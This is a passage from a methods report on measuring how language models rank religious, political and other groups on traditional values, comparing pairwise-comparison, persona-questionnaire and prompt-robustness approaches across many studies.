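P(i chosen over j) = Φ( (u_i − u_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j²) )

Here u is a group's average position, σ is how much the position varies, and Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. If the square root is 1 for every pair, 80 wins out of 100 mean a gap of 0.84 and 90 wins mean a gap of 1.28:

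| Group | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| Amish | 3.58 | 2.12 |
| Farmers | 2.20 | 1.28 |
| Atheists | 0 | 0 |

The two formulas use different units but give the same order and nearly the same spacing. Thurstone's predicts that the Amish beat atheists 98 times, while the other predicts 97. The choice between them rarely matters much for a ranking, but Thurstone's allows σ to differ between groups, so it can represent a group whose place is uncertain.

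Both formulas have trouble with unanimous answers. If the Amish win every comparison, the odds are infinite and no finite score fits. This is most likely to happen at the top and bottom of a ranking, where readers look first. A researcher can add a penalty that limits extreme scores, or use the model's probabilities for the two answers instead of counting choices. Repeating a question doesn't help if the model runs at its least random setting, because it will tend to give the same answer each time.

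The order of the names can also influence the choice, so researchers usually ask each question in both orders. A model that always picks the first-named group then produces a tie instead of a false ranking. Comparing two candidates side by side can create differences that single ratings don't show. Rozado (2026) describes a study in which models favoured women's résumés when comparing them in pairs, but not when assessing each résumé individually.

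Comparisons also take many more questions than ratings. Eighty groups need 80 ratings but form 3,160 pairs, which means 6,320 questions if each pair is presented in both orders, before any repetition. Comparing each group with only a sample of the others reduces the number. Li (2025) estimated the error rates of six chat models from their pairwise comparisons of texts and concluded that the method scales poorly to longer lists.

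The scores also only show how each group compares with the others on the list. If the list contained only hippies, vegans and atheists, one of them would still score as the most traditional, and you couldn't tell from its score that all three are at the modern end of the scale. Adding a few ratings, or a few groups from the traditional end, would fix this.

### SCoUT

Wu and colleagues' SCoUT is the most thorough use of comparisons so far, though it covers warmth and competence rather than beliefs. Its 98 groups include occupations, ethnic groups and political affiliations. The researchers asked a language model which group in each pair was warmer or more competent, repeatedly and in both orders, and fitted Thurstone's model to the answers.

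To check whether a single scale can represent the choices, they held back some of the pairs and used the scores to predict the choices in those pairs. For Llama 3.1 70B, about 95 per cent of the predictions were right on both dimensions, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For the smallest DeepSeek model, only 75 per cent were right for competence and 69 for warmth, but a prompt that told it to reason before choosing raised these to 88 and 84. Small models seem to choose more haphazardly, and some reasoning makes them more consistent. With prompts that asked for reasoning, the rankings from five models agreed closely, with average rank correlations of 0.92 for warmth and 0.97 for competence.

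Wu and colleagues present the comparison scores as finer-grained than STEREOMAP's ratings. The ties support this claim, but the wider reported range does not, because they rescaled their own scores to a standard deviation of 1, while the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.71. The warmth ratings span 5.2 of their own standard deviations, slightly more than the 4.7 spanned by the comparison scores.

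Finer distinctions also aren't necessarily more accurate. The researchers grouped the scores into four clusters, which fit psychological theory. Doctors and teachers, for instance, landed in the warm and competent cluster, and CEOs and lawyers in the cold and competent one. But the researchers didn't measure how well the order of all 98 groups matches human ratings. Licht and colleagues did check agreement with human ratings, but for texts. Comparisons did better than plain ratings there too, but probability-weighted ratings did as well or better at a small fraction of the cost. Weighted ratings are therefore probably the better first choice for someone with access to a model's probabilities.

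The other half of SCoUT looks for the scores inside the model. Wu's team focused on attention heads, small components in each layer that pass information between the words of a text. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a neutral prompt with a group's name, recorded each head's output, and fitted a linear formula (a "probe") that predicts the group's score from that output. The best head's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the warmth scores and 0.90 with the competence scores. The most accurate heads were mostly in the upper-middle layers.

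These figures may make the probes look more accurate than they are. Each head in this model outputs 128 numbers and there are only 98 groups, so a formula could fit the scores fairly well by chance. The paper doesn't report testing the probes on groups left out of the fitting, but it does test them on ordinary descriptive words that people had rated for warmth and competence. The probes gave higher scores to the warm and competent words, which is some evidence that the fit isn't due only to chance.

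The researchers then altered the heads while the model was writing. They added a multiple of the probe's direction to each selected head's output:

new output = old output + α × w

Here w is the set of weights in the probe, and α sets the strength and direction of the change. In a story about a CEO meeting a stranger, a negative α made the CEO guarded and a positive one made the CEO friendly and eager to help. The team also had the model write reviews of professors of different races and genders, and used a separate classifier to score how "communal" (roughly, how caring and cooperative) the language was. The average score was 57.5 without any change, 40.4 with α at −30 and 86.7 with α at +30. Setting α to −30 lowered the score for every group except Hispanic men, whose score rose from 49.4 to 57.0.

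The heads affect how warmly the model writes. It is less certain that they produce the ranking, because the researchers didn't repeat the comparisons with the heads altered to see if any groups changed places. The same procedure would work with "more traditional" in place of "warmer", and several of the 98 groups would suit that comparison.

### Which groups come out at each end

Nobody seems to have published a chat model's ranking of religious, political and occupational groups on a traditional or conservative scale under a single prompt in 2025 or 2026, so the top and bottom groups for current models are unknown. The available evidence covers other groups or only part of the question.

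Ostrow and Lopez collected the words that language models and human participants used for seven social groups. GPT-3.5's five most frequent words for heterosexual people included "traditional" and "conservative", as did its five for men. Its five for nonbinary people included "progressive". For heterosexual people, Gemini also listed "traditional", while Llama and the human participants listed "conservative". No such words were among the most frequent for women or gay men. Heterosexual people and men would therefore probably rank as the most traditional of the seven groups and nonbinary people as the least, though the researchers never asked for that ranking.

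For ethnic and regional groups, the closest study is *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* by Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata (2025), who had four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, write debates between an expert from a "modern" region and one from a "stereotyped" region. The models had to choose both experts from among Westerners, Arabs, Africans, Indians and South Asians. They consistently gave Westerners the modern role. They gave Africans the stereotyped role in up to 77 per cent of debates about backwardness, and Arabs that role in at least 89 per cent of debates about religion.

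The prompt requires the model to assign a stereotype to someone, and "backward" is an insult, whereas "traditional" need not be. The result is therefore not a ranking from modern to traditional. A model could associate Africans with poverty without rating them as especially attached to custom.

*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, by a team led by Aliah Zewail, compared GPT models' estimates of the average person's values in 48 countries with a survey of 93,198 people. The six values included loyalty, authority and purity, which are known as the binding foundations. The models underestimated purity in particular. A conference abstract by Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, reports that the estimates were less accurate for non-Western countries, especially those in the Middle East. An error of the same size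 everywhere would not change the order of the countries, but uneven errors could, so the positions of these countries in a ranking on purity would be the most doubtful.

Comparisons of places show a similar pattern. For *The silicon gaze* (2026), Kerche, Zook and Graham sent ChatGPT 20.3 million queries about countries, states, cities and neighbourhoods, such as where people are smarter. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*, the model tended to choose richer regions, such as the United States and Western Europe, as smarter and more innovative. "Innovative" is about as close as these questions come to the modern end of the scale.

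Euronews (2026) reported that those answers came from GPT-4o mini. In Axios' *What ChatGPT secretly thinks about San Diego* (2026), a ChatGPT spokesperson objected that forced choices and older models don't reflect typical use or current behaviour. The objection about older models is fair and applies to nearly every result in this area. The objection about forced choices is weaker. Few users ask a chatbot which of two groups is more traditional, but the same associations can appear in more ordinary tasks. When Ostrow and Lopez had the models write stories and character descriptions, "traditional" was one of the words that most distinguished Llama's texts about heterosexual people from the rest.

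## Having a model answer a values questionnaire as a member of a group

Ratings, word lists and comparisons all have a model describe a group. With a persona prompt, the researcher instead tells the model to answer as a member of the group, such as a Muslim or an atheist, and gives it a questionnaire written for people. The researcher can then look for differences between the two sets of answers without asking the model to compare the groups.

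### From persona to ranking

The procedure has four steps:

1. Write a persona that includes the group, such as a religion.
2. Give the model the persona and a questionnaire item, and have it choose an answer.
3. Turn the answers into numbers and average the items that belong to the same value.
4. Average the scores of all personas from the same group, and sort the groups.

In *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (2024, revised 2026), Lee, Lee and Cho had language models answer values questionnaires as hundreds of different personas. They chose each persona's age, sex, religion, ethnic group, occupation, country and other attributes at random. One persona is a 43-year-old Black Protestant man who was born in Romania and lives in Uruguay with his partner and children. He works part-time in a semi-skilled job, has only an early-childhood education, and is near the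 top of the income scale.

The model then reads an item from a 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. One of the three items on keeping up tradition asks how much it matters to this man to hold on to traditional values and ways of thinking. The model picks one of six answers, from "not like you at all" to "very much like you". Models often reply with a paragraph instead of a letter, so the team used another model, Claude 3 Haiku, to match each reply to an option.

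Few such men exist, but drawing the attributes at random makes Protestant personas no more likely than Muslim ones to be old, poor or Romanian. A difference between their averages should therefore come from the word "Protestant" or "Muslim" and not from anything else in the description.

Some respondents choose high answers for everything. Researchers correct for this by subtracting a respondent's average over all items from their score for each value, as *AI and My Values* (2026) describes for human participants. A persona that scores 4.3 on Tradition and averages 3.5 over all items gets a corrected Tradition score of +0.8. If its average were also 4.3, the corrected score would be zero.

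Researchers also differ in how they present the items. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) put all 36 items of a moral questionnaire into one prompt. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, asked one question at a time so that earlier questions couldn't affect later answers, and repeated each question ten times per persona. At a setting with little randomness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always gave the same rating, while DeepSeek V3's ratings typically varied by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5. A ranking from a model like DeepSeek V3 therefore needs more repetitions of each question.

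### Religion and Tradition

Religion had by far its largest effect on Tradition. These are the average scores for every denomination that Lee and colleagues tested:

| Persona's religion | Average Tradition score | Points above personas with no religion |
|---|---|---|
| Orthodox | 4.32 | 1.84 |
| Muslim | 4.22 | 1.74 |
| Buddhist | 4.05 | 1.57 |
| Jewish | 4.04 | 1.56 |
| Hindu | 4.02 | 1.54 |
| Catholic | 3.89 | 1.41 |
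| Protestant | 3.76 | 1.28 |
| None | 2.48 | – |

The paper numbers the six answers from 1 to 6 in one place and from 0 to 5 in another. A score of 4.32 could therefore be close to "moderately like you" or to "like you", but the groups rank in the same order either way.

To compare religion with other attributes, the team used Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

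d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and one of 0.8 is large. The largest d between any two religions on Tradition was 1.42, compared with 0.53 between any two ethnic groups and 0.005 between men and women. If the scores followed bell curves, a d of 1.42 would mean that a random answer from the higher-scoring group exceeds one from the lower-scoring group about 84 per cent of the time. The figure would be about 65 per cent for a d of 0.53 and about 50 per cent for 0.005.

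Picking the largest difference favours attributes with many categories, since eight religions form 28 pairs and two sexes form only one, but this can hardly explain the gap between 1.42 and 0.53. On Universalism (concern for all people and for nature), the largest d between religions was only 0.32, so religious personas did not simply give higher answers to everything.

The order of the religious denominations is much less certain than the gap between religious and non-religious personas. The results come from about 25,600 answers to all 57 items, which leaves roughly 170 answers about Tradition per denomination. If the largest d is between Orthodox and non-religious personas, the standard deviation is about 1.3 points, and each average has a margin of error of at least 0.2. Buddhist, Jewish and Hindu personas are then effectively tied, and the Orthodox lead over Muslim personas could be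 due to chance.

The table also pools Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Command-R+, three models that are now old. The paper doesn't rank the groups separately for each model, so one model could be responsible for much of the spread. The personas had occupations, from clerical worker to farm owner, but the paper doesn't report Tradition scores by occupation. The team could probably calculate them from the same answers.

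### Which values move with the persona

The main part of Lee's study covers seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and asks how much personas change a model's answers at all. On average, about 60 per cent of a model's answers to a questionnaire item fell on one option, whatever the persona. The team calls this tendency inertia and measures it with an index based on entropy, which is a measure of how spread out the answers are:

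I = 1 − H / log₂ 6

Here H is the entropy of the answers over the six options, in bits. If every persona gives the same answer, H is 0 and the index is 1. If the answers are spread evenly over all six options, H is log₂ 6, or 2.585, and the index is 0. If they are split evenly between two options, H is 1 and the index is 1 − 1/2.585, or 0.61.

The team also measured steerability, meaning how much the distribution of answers changes when the prompt includes a persona. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The results for the five moral foundations, averaged over the models, are:

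| Foundation | Inertia | Steerability | Answers on the two most common adjacent options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.50 | 0.29 | 91% |
| Harm | 0.46 | 0.29 | 89% |
| Loyalty | 0.20 | 0.47 | 68% |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.48 | 66% |
| Purity | 0.17 | 0.43 | 62% |

Loyalty, authority and purity are convenient for ranking groups on conservative values because conservatives stress these foundations more than liberals do. A ranking on harm or fairness would barely separate the groups, since nearly all of them would get one of the same two answers.

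The split is more consistent across models for inertia than for steerability. Harm and fairness had the highest inertia in all seven models. The paper claims that the split also holds for steerability in all seven, but its detailed results list only six models, and three of those don't fit. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for instance, personas changed the answers on fairness more than those on loyalty.

Low inertia also doesn't prove that personas cause the spread in answers, because the index appears to pool all the items for a foundation. If a model agrees strongly with one purity item and rejects another, its answers will be spread out even if they are the same under every persona.

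Lee and colleagues suggest that harm and fairness scores stay stable because companies train models to avoid harm and treat people fairly, while leaving values that vary between cultures more flexible. They add that much of the training text comes from Western sources that favour individual rights. They didn't test either explanation.

Newer models show the same split. Costa and colleagues gave 100 personas to 15 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, and calculated how much average ratings differed between personas. Their figures imply a typical difference of about 0.9 points for loyalty, authority and purity together, compared with 0.6 for harm and fairness. In all 15 models, ratings varied more on the three conservative-leaning foundations than on the other two.

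The same study also suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the harm and fairness ratings had little room to rise. Without a persona, the models' average ratings were already 4.1 for harm and 4.4 for fairness out of 5, compared with 2.0 to 2.6 for the other three. Training may well be why the harm and fairness ratings started so high, but their small movement doesn't necessarily mean that models hold these values more firmly.

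### Shuffling the questions

To check that the order of the items didn't create the pattern, Lee and colleagues repeated the moral questionnaire with 60 personas and a random item order. These are the scores after subtracting the overall average:

| Foundation | Original order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | +0.60 | +0.14 |
| Purity | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| Loyalty | −0.05 | −0.35 |
| Fairness | −0.29 | +0.04 |
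| Authority | −0.54 | −0.08 |

The paper concludes that the model's moral orientation stays stable, and it reports a correlation of 0.77 between the two versions. The table hardly supports this conclusion, since purity overtakes harm and loyalty falls from third place to last. Three of the ten pairs of foundations change order, for a Kendall's tau of 0.4, and the five printed scores correlate at only about 0.49. The reported 0.77 may come from individual items.

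The original-order column puts fairness below average and purity above average, whereas the main results show the opposite for all seven models. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

This test ranks values within a model rather than ranking groups, and it doesn't include the Tradition items. Lee and colleagues didn't check whether shuffling the items changes the order of the religions, so anyone using the method should recalculate the group order after each shuffle.

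### Hiding the value in everyday advice

A Tradition item that contains the word "traditional" makes its purpose obvious. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure values less directly. They collected 104 real questions from chatbot users, an advice column and a Reddit forum, and had GPT-4o write five replies to each. Then 681 people rated how similar the replies were to their own thoughts and filled in a short version of Schwartz's questionnaire. An average of 46 people rated each reply.

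A reply counts as a Tradition item if people who score higher on Tradition tend to identify with it more (a correlation of at least 0.3), even if the reply doesn't mention tradition. To score a model, the team uses six versions of a prompt to ask how similar each reply is to the model's own thoughts, then averages the ratings.

They then gave GPT-4o one-line personas and recorded how far each one moved its Tradition score from the score without a persona:

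| Persona | Change in Tradition |
|---|---|
| Muslim | +0.47 |
| Protestant | +0.29 |
| Hindu | +0.22 |
| Jewish | +0.13 |
| Atheist | −0.51 |

Muslims rank highest and people without a religion rank lowest, as in Lee's study, which used different models and items. The three groups in between are in the reverse order, withJu­daism's adherents, Hindus and Protestants ranked from highest to lowest in Lee's results and Protestants, Hindus and Jews here.

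The results for other personas are another reason for caution. A left-wing persona raised GPT-4o's Tradition score by 0.43, almost as much as a Muslim persona did, while a right-wing persona raised it by 0.33. In a European survey of 37,498 people, those on the right scored higher on Tradition than those on the left. GPT-4o also scored 0.58 higher on Tradition when answering as a man than as a woman, but in the survey women scored slightly higher than men.

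Any persona probably changes how GPT-4o rates these replies, in ways that have little to do with the group. It would be strange if the model actually associated tradition more with the left than with the right. Comparing each persona with a neutral one, such as "You are an adult", would help separate the effect of having a persona from the effect of the group. The test also measured tradition less consistently than any other value, though its reliability was still acceptable by the usual standard.

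### Political personas

Moral questionnaires test conservatism more directly. *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* (Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues, 2025) gave a moral questionnaire to four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one version of the prompt, the model answered as a liberal or a conservative. In another, it answered as one of 28 people with a short biography, such as a 61-year-old Protestant who owns a hardware store in Iowa. The researchers based the biographies on surveys of the traits most common among American liberals and conservatives.

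The published differences between the models and a 2009 study of people make it possible to work out how far apart liberals and conservatives were in each case, in points on a six-point scale:

| Foundation | People | Ideology named | Biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Authority | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Conservatives score above liberals in all three columns, so the order is right. The gap widens as the persona becomes more detailed, reaching about two and a half times the human gap for purity and more than three times for authority. Most of the excess comes from the conservative scores. The team suspects that the models amplify cultural stereotypes of conservatives, though it notes that the human data are old and include far more liberals than conservatives.

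The paper's most striking figures are d values of 2.64 for authority and 2.30 for purity between the conservative biographies and real conservatives, but these partly reflect how little the answers varied. For authority, the difference in points was about three times as large with a biography as with the ideology alone, but d was more than five times as large because the standard deviation used to calculate it was smaller.

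The biographies can't be used to separate the effects of politics and religion, because none of the 14 liberal characters belongs to a religion. They are atheists, agnostics, a secular humanist and a retired lawyer who stays out of religious organisations. A high purity score for the conservatives could therefore reflect their religion as much as their politics. Including left-wing believers would help separate the two. A persona prompt could describe one in a sentence, but Lee's personas don't specify politics, and Han's team varied one attribute at a time.

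In *The Hidden Bias*, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2026) gave eight models the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz that scores people from left to right on economics and from libertarian to authoritarian on social matters. The social axis comes closest to the conservative scales in this report, although authoritarian is not the same as traditional and the quiz isn't scientifically validated. Each model answered as itself and as 19 personas, including four ethnic groups.

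The table shows how far each ethnic persona moved four of the models on the social axis, with positive numbers meaning more authoritarian:

| Persona | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | +0.25 | −0.14 | −0.13 | +0.04 |
| Asian | +0.21 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| Latino | +0.10 | −0.19 | +0.12 | +0.04 |
| Black | −0.05 | +0.02 | −0.13 | +0.04 |

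No ranking of ethnic groups holds across all the models. White personas score as the most authoritarian in one model and tie for the least authoritarian in another, while Llama scores all four groups alike. The gaps between the printed scores suggest that changing one answer moves a score by roughly 0.04 to 0.08, so some of the groups' ranks depend on one or two answers.

The largest ethnic shift in the study was on the economic axis, where a white persona moved Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.61 points to the right, from −0.81 to −0.20, which is still left of centre. These scores treat a positive shift as a move to the right, as the paper's text does. The printed formula subtracts the persona's score from the baseline, which would make a positive shift a move to the left and put this persona outside the possible range of −1 to 1.

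Löhr and colleagues also compared "explicit" stereotypes, which they elicited with personas such as "French speaking person", with "implicit" ones, which they elicited by giving the test in a language such as French without a persona. The French persona barely changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores, but the French test moved them 0.24 to the right and 0.22 towards authoritarian. The Czech persona and the Czech test both moved GPT-4.1 mini's scores to the right and towards authoritarian, and the test had the larger effect.

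The team takes this as evidence of hidden stereotypes that are stronger than the open ones, but other explanations are possible. The translated statements may differ slightly in meaning, or the model may have learned different politics from French text without linking them to French speakers. The persona results are easier to interpret when ranking groups because the questions are always in English.

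### Estimate or caricature

A model that answers as an Orthodox Christian might be estimating what Orthodox Christians value, or it might be repeating a stereotype of them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some of the effect of religion on Tradition may be "stereotype reproduction". They claim only that religion changes the answers about Tradition more than those about other values, and they don't present the result as an accurate picture of any culture.

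In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models personas that differed in gender, age, politics or education, and compared the resulting changes in ten values with differences between real groups in a European survey. On a 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, the changes went in the same direction as the human differences in 62 of 80 cases, but they were more than three times as large. The match was close for age and politics, and almost absent for women and for people with a university education.

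They then looked at the probability that each model would write the replies in Han's collection when a user asked for advice. The personas changed these probabilities too, but the direction of the change matched the human differences in 40 of 80 cases, as expected by chance. So a model can answer a questionnaire as a conservative would without giving the advice a conservative would give.

The wording of the questionnaire probably explains part of this. When Song and colleagues asked the models which value each item measures, the models did well on the questionnaire items and very poorly on Han's replies. A model that reads "You are Muslim" and then a question about traditional values can combine the two directly, so it may be doing little more than answering "How traditional are Muslims?"

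This exaggeration is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what Muslims or conservatives value. It matters less for a ranking of the model's own stereotypes, since the exaggeration is part of the stereotype. But it is uneven. In Smith-Vaniz's results, the answers given as a conservative moved much further from the human data than those given as a liberal. With eighty groups, this unevenness could easily change the order of some of them.

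Some researchers use values questionnaires to check that a model has adopted a persona, as *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) did for cultural personas with a Schwartz survey. If the scores match expectations, the model can at least reproduce what people expect of the culture. The scores could still reflect either a good estimate of the group's values or a cliché, and distinguishing the two requires data from members of the group.

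## Testing whether the ranking survives a change of prompt

A prompt that puts the Amish first and atheists last may give a different order after a small change in wording. To find out, a researcher has to ask the same model again with other prompt versions and compare the rankings. A prompt version is one fixed wording and layout of the question, and writing one means making at least eight choices. The last column of this table gives plausible ways for each choice to move a group, not measured effects:

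| Choice | Two versions | How it could move a group |
|---|---|---|
| Trait word | "traditional" / "conservative" | Left-wing believers drop |
| Ends of the scale | "not traditional" to "traditional" / "modern" to "traditional" | Japanese people drop, because the model also links them with modern technology |
| Point of view | American society's / the model's own | Muslims move to the middle, because the model avoids generalising about them in its own name |
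| Group's label | "farmers" / "agricultural business owners" | Farmers drop, because the new label suggests a modern company |
| Groups per prompt | one / all of them | Farmers drop, because they look less traditional next to the Amish |
| Order of options | "modern" first / "traditional" first | Nurses move, because the model is unsure and leans towards the first option |
| Reasons | number only / reasons first | Catholics drop, because the reasons mention liberal Catholics |
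| Language | English / Spanish | Catholics drop, because much Spanish text treats them as the ordinary majority |

Replacing "traditional" with "conservative" changes the question, so a different ranking is unsurprising and may be informative. Changing the point of view also changes the question, and changing the label often does. Reversing the order of the options does not, so if the groups' ranking changes after a reversal, it depended partly on the order in which the options were listed.

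### An invented example

Suppose a researcher asks a model about six groups with two prompt versions and averages 20 runs for each score. All the numbers are invented:

| Group | Version 1 | Rank | Version 2 | Rank | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amish | 95 | 1 | 82 | 2 | −13 |
| Catholics | 78 | 2 | 66 | 3 | −12 |
| Farmers | 74 | 3 | 84 | 1 | +10 |
| Nurses | 55 | 4 | 48 | 4 | −7 |
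| Artists | 30 | 5 | 18 | 6 | −12 |
| Atheists | 24 | 6 | 26 | 5 | +2 |

Six groups form 15 pairs. Twelve keep their order and three reverse it, so Kendall's tau is (12 − 3) / 15, or 0.60. Spearman's rho uses d, the difference between a group's two ranks:

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 8) / (6 × 35) = 0.77

Both numbers suggest fairly good agreement. Yet farmers have replaced the Amish at the top, and artists have replaced atheists at the bottom.

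Some of these differences could be due to chance. If single answers have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of 20 answers has a standard error of 5/√20, or about 1.1, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.6. In version 2, farmers lead the Amish by only 2 points, which could easily be chance. Artists are 8 points below atheists, about five standard errors, so that order is unlikely to be due to chance. The opposite order in version 1, where atheists are 6 points below artists, is also unlikely to be due to chance, so running either prompt more often would not resolve the disagreement.

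The top of the list shows why it helps to look at changes in scores as well as ranks. The Amish led by 21 points in version 1, and that lead disappeared in version 2. The prompt therefore matters, even though we can't tell from the data whether farmers or the Amish now come first.

The average score fell by 5.3 points between the versions, which would not by itself change the order. But the scores for farmers and atheists rose, gaining 15.3 and 7.3 points relative to the average. These two groups account for all three reversed pairs, and knowing which groups depend on the wording is more useful than knowing tau.

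With more groups, a correlation is even less informative about the top and bottom of the ranking. If the top two of eighty groups trade places, the bottom two do the same, and nothing else changes, tau is still 0.999.

Chance also affects the ends of the ranking more than the rest, because the groups there are picked for having the highest and lowest of many scores. If ten groups were truly tied at the top, the highest of their ten averages would exceed the true score by about 1.7 points by chance alone. The group ranked first would probably not rank first in the next set of runs.

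### Small changes in wording and layout

The choice of template mattered for BERT and RoBERTa in Cao's study. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, showed that even small changes in wording can matter. They rewrote sentences from earlier bias tests while keeping the meaning close. One test used log-probability scores to measure whether RoBERTa associated each trait more with male or with female words. With "[person] is [trait]", 22 per cent of the favourable traits were more associated with male words. The figure was 67 per cent with "was" in place of "is", and only 6 per cent with "can be described as". Changing "is" to "was" would therefore have reversed a ranking of the two groups by favourable traits.

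Their results for a sentiment classifier were less dramatic. Thirteen of 40 rewordings changed the verdict on gender bias. In 12 of these, the difference between men and women only gained or lost statistical significance, and in the other it reversed direction. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) covers a wider set of models and reports consistent findings.

Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, gave 12 models 2,016 questions about gender stereotypes in nine formats. The formats differed only in the instruction and in whether the option letters were capitals. The team checked whether models that scored as more biased than others in one format also did so in another. For questions with too little information to answer, the correlation between the models' scores in two formats ranged from −0.18 to 0.77. Putting four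 solved examples in the prompt raised the lowest correlation to 0.33.

These are old models, and the study ranks models rather than groups. Some of the instability also arose because, with the solved examples, nine of the 12 models scored within about one point of zero on a bias scale from −100 to 100, too close together to rank reliably. Groups in the crowded middle of a ranking on traditional values have the same problem. Solved examples might also make their scores more stable, but a prompt that begins with "Amish: 95" gives the model part of the answer.

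Larger and newer models are also sensitive to layout. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. The tests reversed the order of the options or had the model reply with the option's text instead of its number. All five models changed their answers significantly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data. A change of layout could therefore shift a model's answers by more than the typical distance between a country's answers and the average.

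The study measured the models' own opinions, so it doesn't show whether reversing the scale would change a ranking of groups. The order would change only if some groups shifted more than others, which the study didn't test. Lee's shuffled questionnaire has the same limit.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) put World Values Survey questions to language models and found that the answers sometimes depended on whether "God" had a capital letter or whether "organisation" was spelled with an s or a z. The models also chose some answer labels over others regardless of their meaning, such as "somewhat important" over "moderately important". To correct for this, the study used six to 20 paraphrases of each question and pooled the answers. Pooling would keep any one wording from deciding a group's place in a ranking, provided that the paraphrases have the same meaning.

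Translation raises the same difficulty, because a Spanish prompt differs from an English one in wording as well as language. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared five models' political positions across languages, using both a questionnaire's official wording and a paraphrase. Four of the five models showed a robust shift on the economic axis between Spanish and English with the paraphrase, but only Mistral Large did with the official wording. Researchers therefore need several wordings in each language to measure how Spanish changes a ranking.

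### Reasons and randomness

Khan and colleagues also tested larger changes to the prompt. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters in opposing cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist, to produce 600 pairs. The five models then judged the letters under different conditions. The table gives the smallest and largest effects across six cultural dimensions:

| What changed | Smallest effect | Largest effect |
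|---|---|---|
| Reasons before the rating, or a rating only | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| Role: hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Letters judged together or separately | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Scale with four, five or six points | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The measure for prompt changes with two conditions differs slightly from the one for changes with three, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, asking for reasons clearly could change a result the most, while the length of the scale made little difference. Asking for reasons had the largest effect on letters that stressed long-term or short-term thinking and almost no effect on letters about hierarchy.

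Reasons don't push every result in the same direction. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small open models and compared the answers with those of people in six countries. The table shows how far a Mistral model was from Americans, measured as the average squared difference after rescaling all answers to run from 0 to 1:

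| Prompt | Most likely answer only | Many varied answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 0.094 | 0.041 |
| Reasons first | 0.188 | 0.022 |

Asking for reasons roughly halved the distance between the model and Americans when the model's answers could vary, and doubled it when the model always gave its most likely answer. For comparison, the distances between the Western countries ranged from 0.009 to 0.024, and the largest distance between any two of the six countries was 0.069. Depending on the settings, the model was either about as close to Americans as another Western country is, or farther from them than Iranians are from Germans.

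Part of the gap between the two columns probably arises because a single answer has to be a whole number, while an average of many answers, like a population average, can fall between two whole numbers. But asking for reasons had opposite effects, so testing each choice in isolation could be misleading.

### Groups rated alone or side by side

A model can exaggerate the contrast between two groups when a prompt presents them together. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, using 2,019 pairs of tweets. Each pair expressed the same thing in African American Vernacular English and in Standard American English. Three models rated the tweets, either one at a time or side by side, from 1 to 5 on 12 traits such as intelligence and rudeness.

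When the models rated the versions separately, they already scored the standard ones higher on favourable traits and lower on unfavourable ones. When they rated the versions side by side, the gap grew for most traits in all three models. In DeepSeek-V3, Cohen's d increased by about 52 per cent on average. Some other Llama models, tested as a check, showed the same direction of bias but a weaker increase, so the size of the effect depends on the model.

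The direction of the difference between the two dialects reversed only for traits such as determination, where the difference was already close to zero. The study covers just two dialects, but it suggests that side-by-side prompts mostly widen the gaps between groups that already differ, and may reorder groups that are nearly tied. With eighty groups in one prompt, the widening could also depend on which groups are listed near each other, which the study could not test.

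Naming the dialect ("This tweet is written in AAVE") widened the gap for DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model when the tweets were side by side. When the tweets were separate, the label reduced bias in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama, so testing only single tweets would have made labels seem helpful.

### The group's name and the point of view

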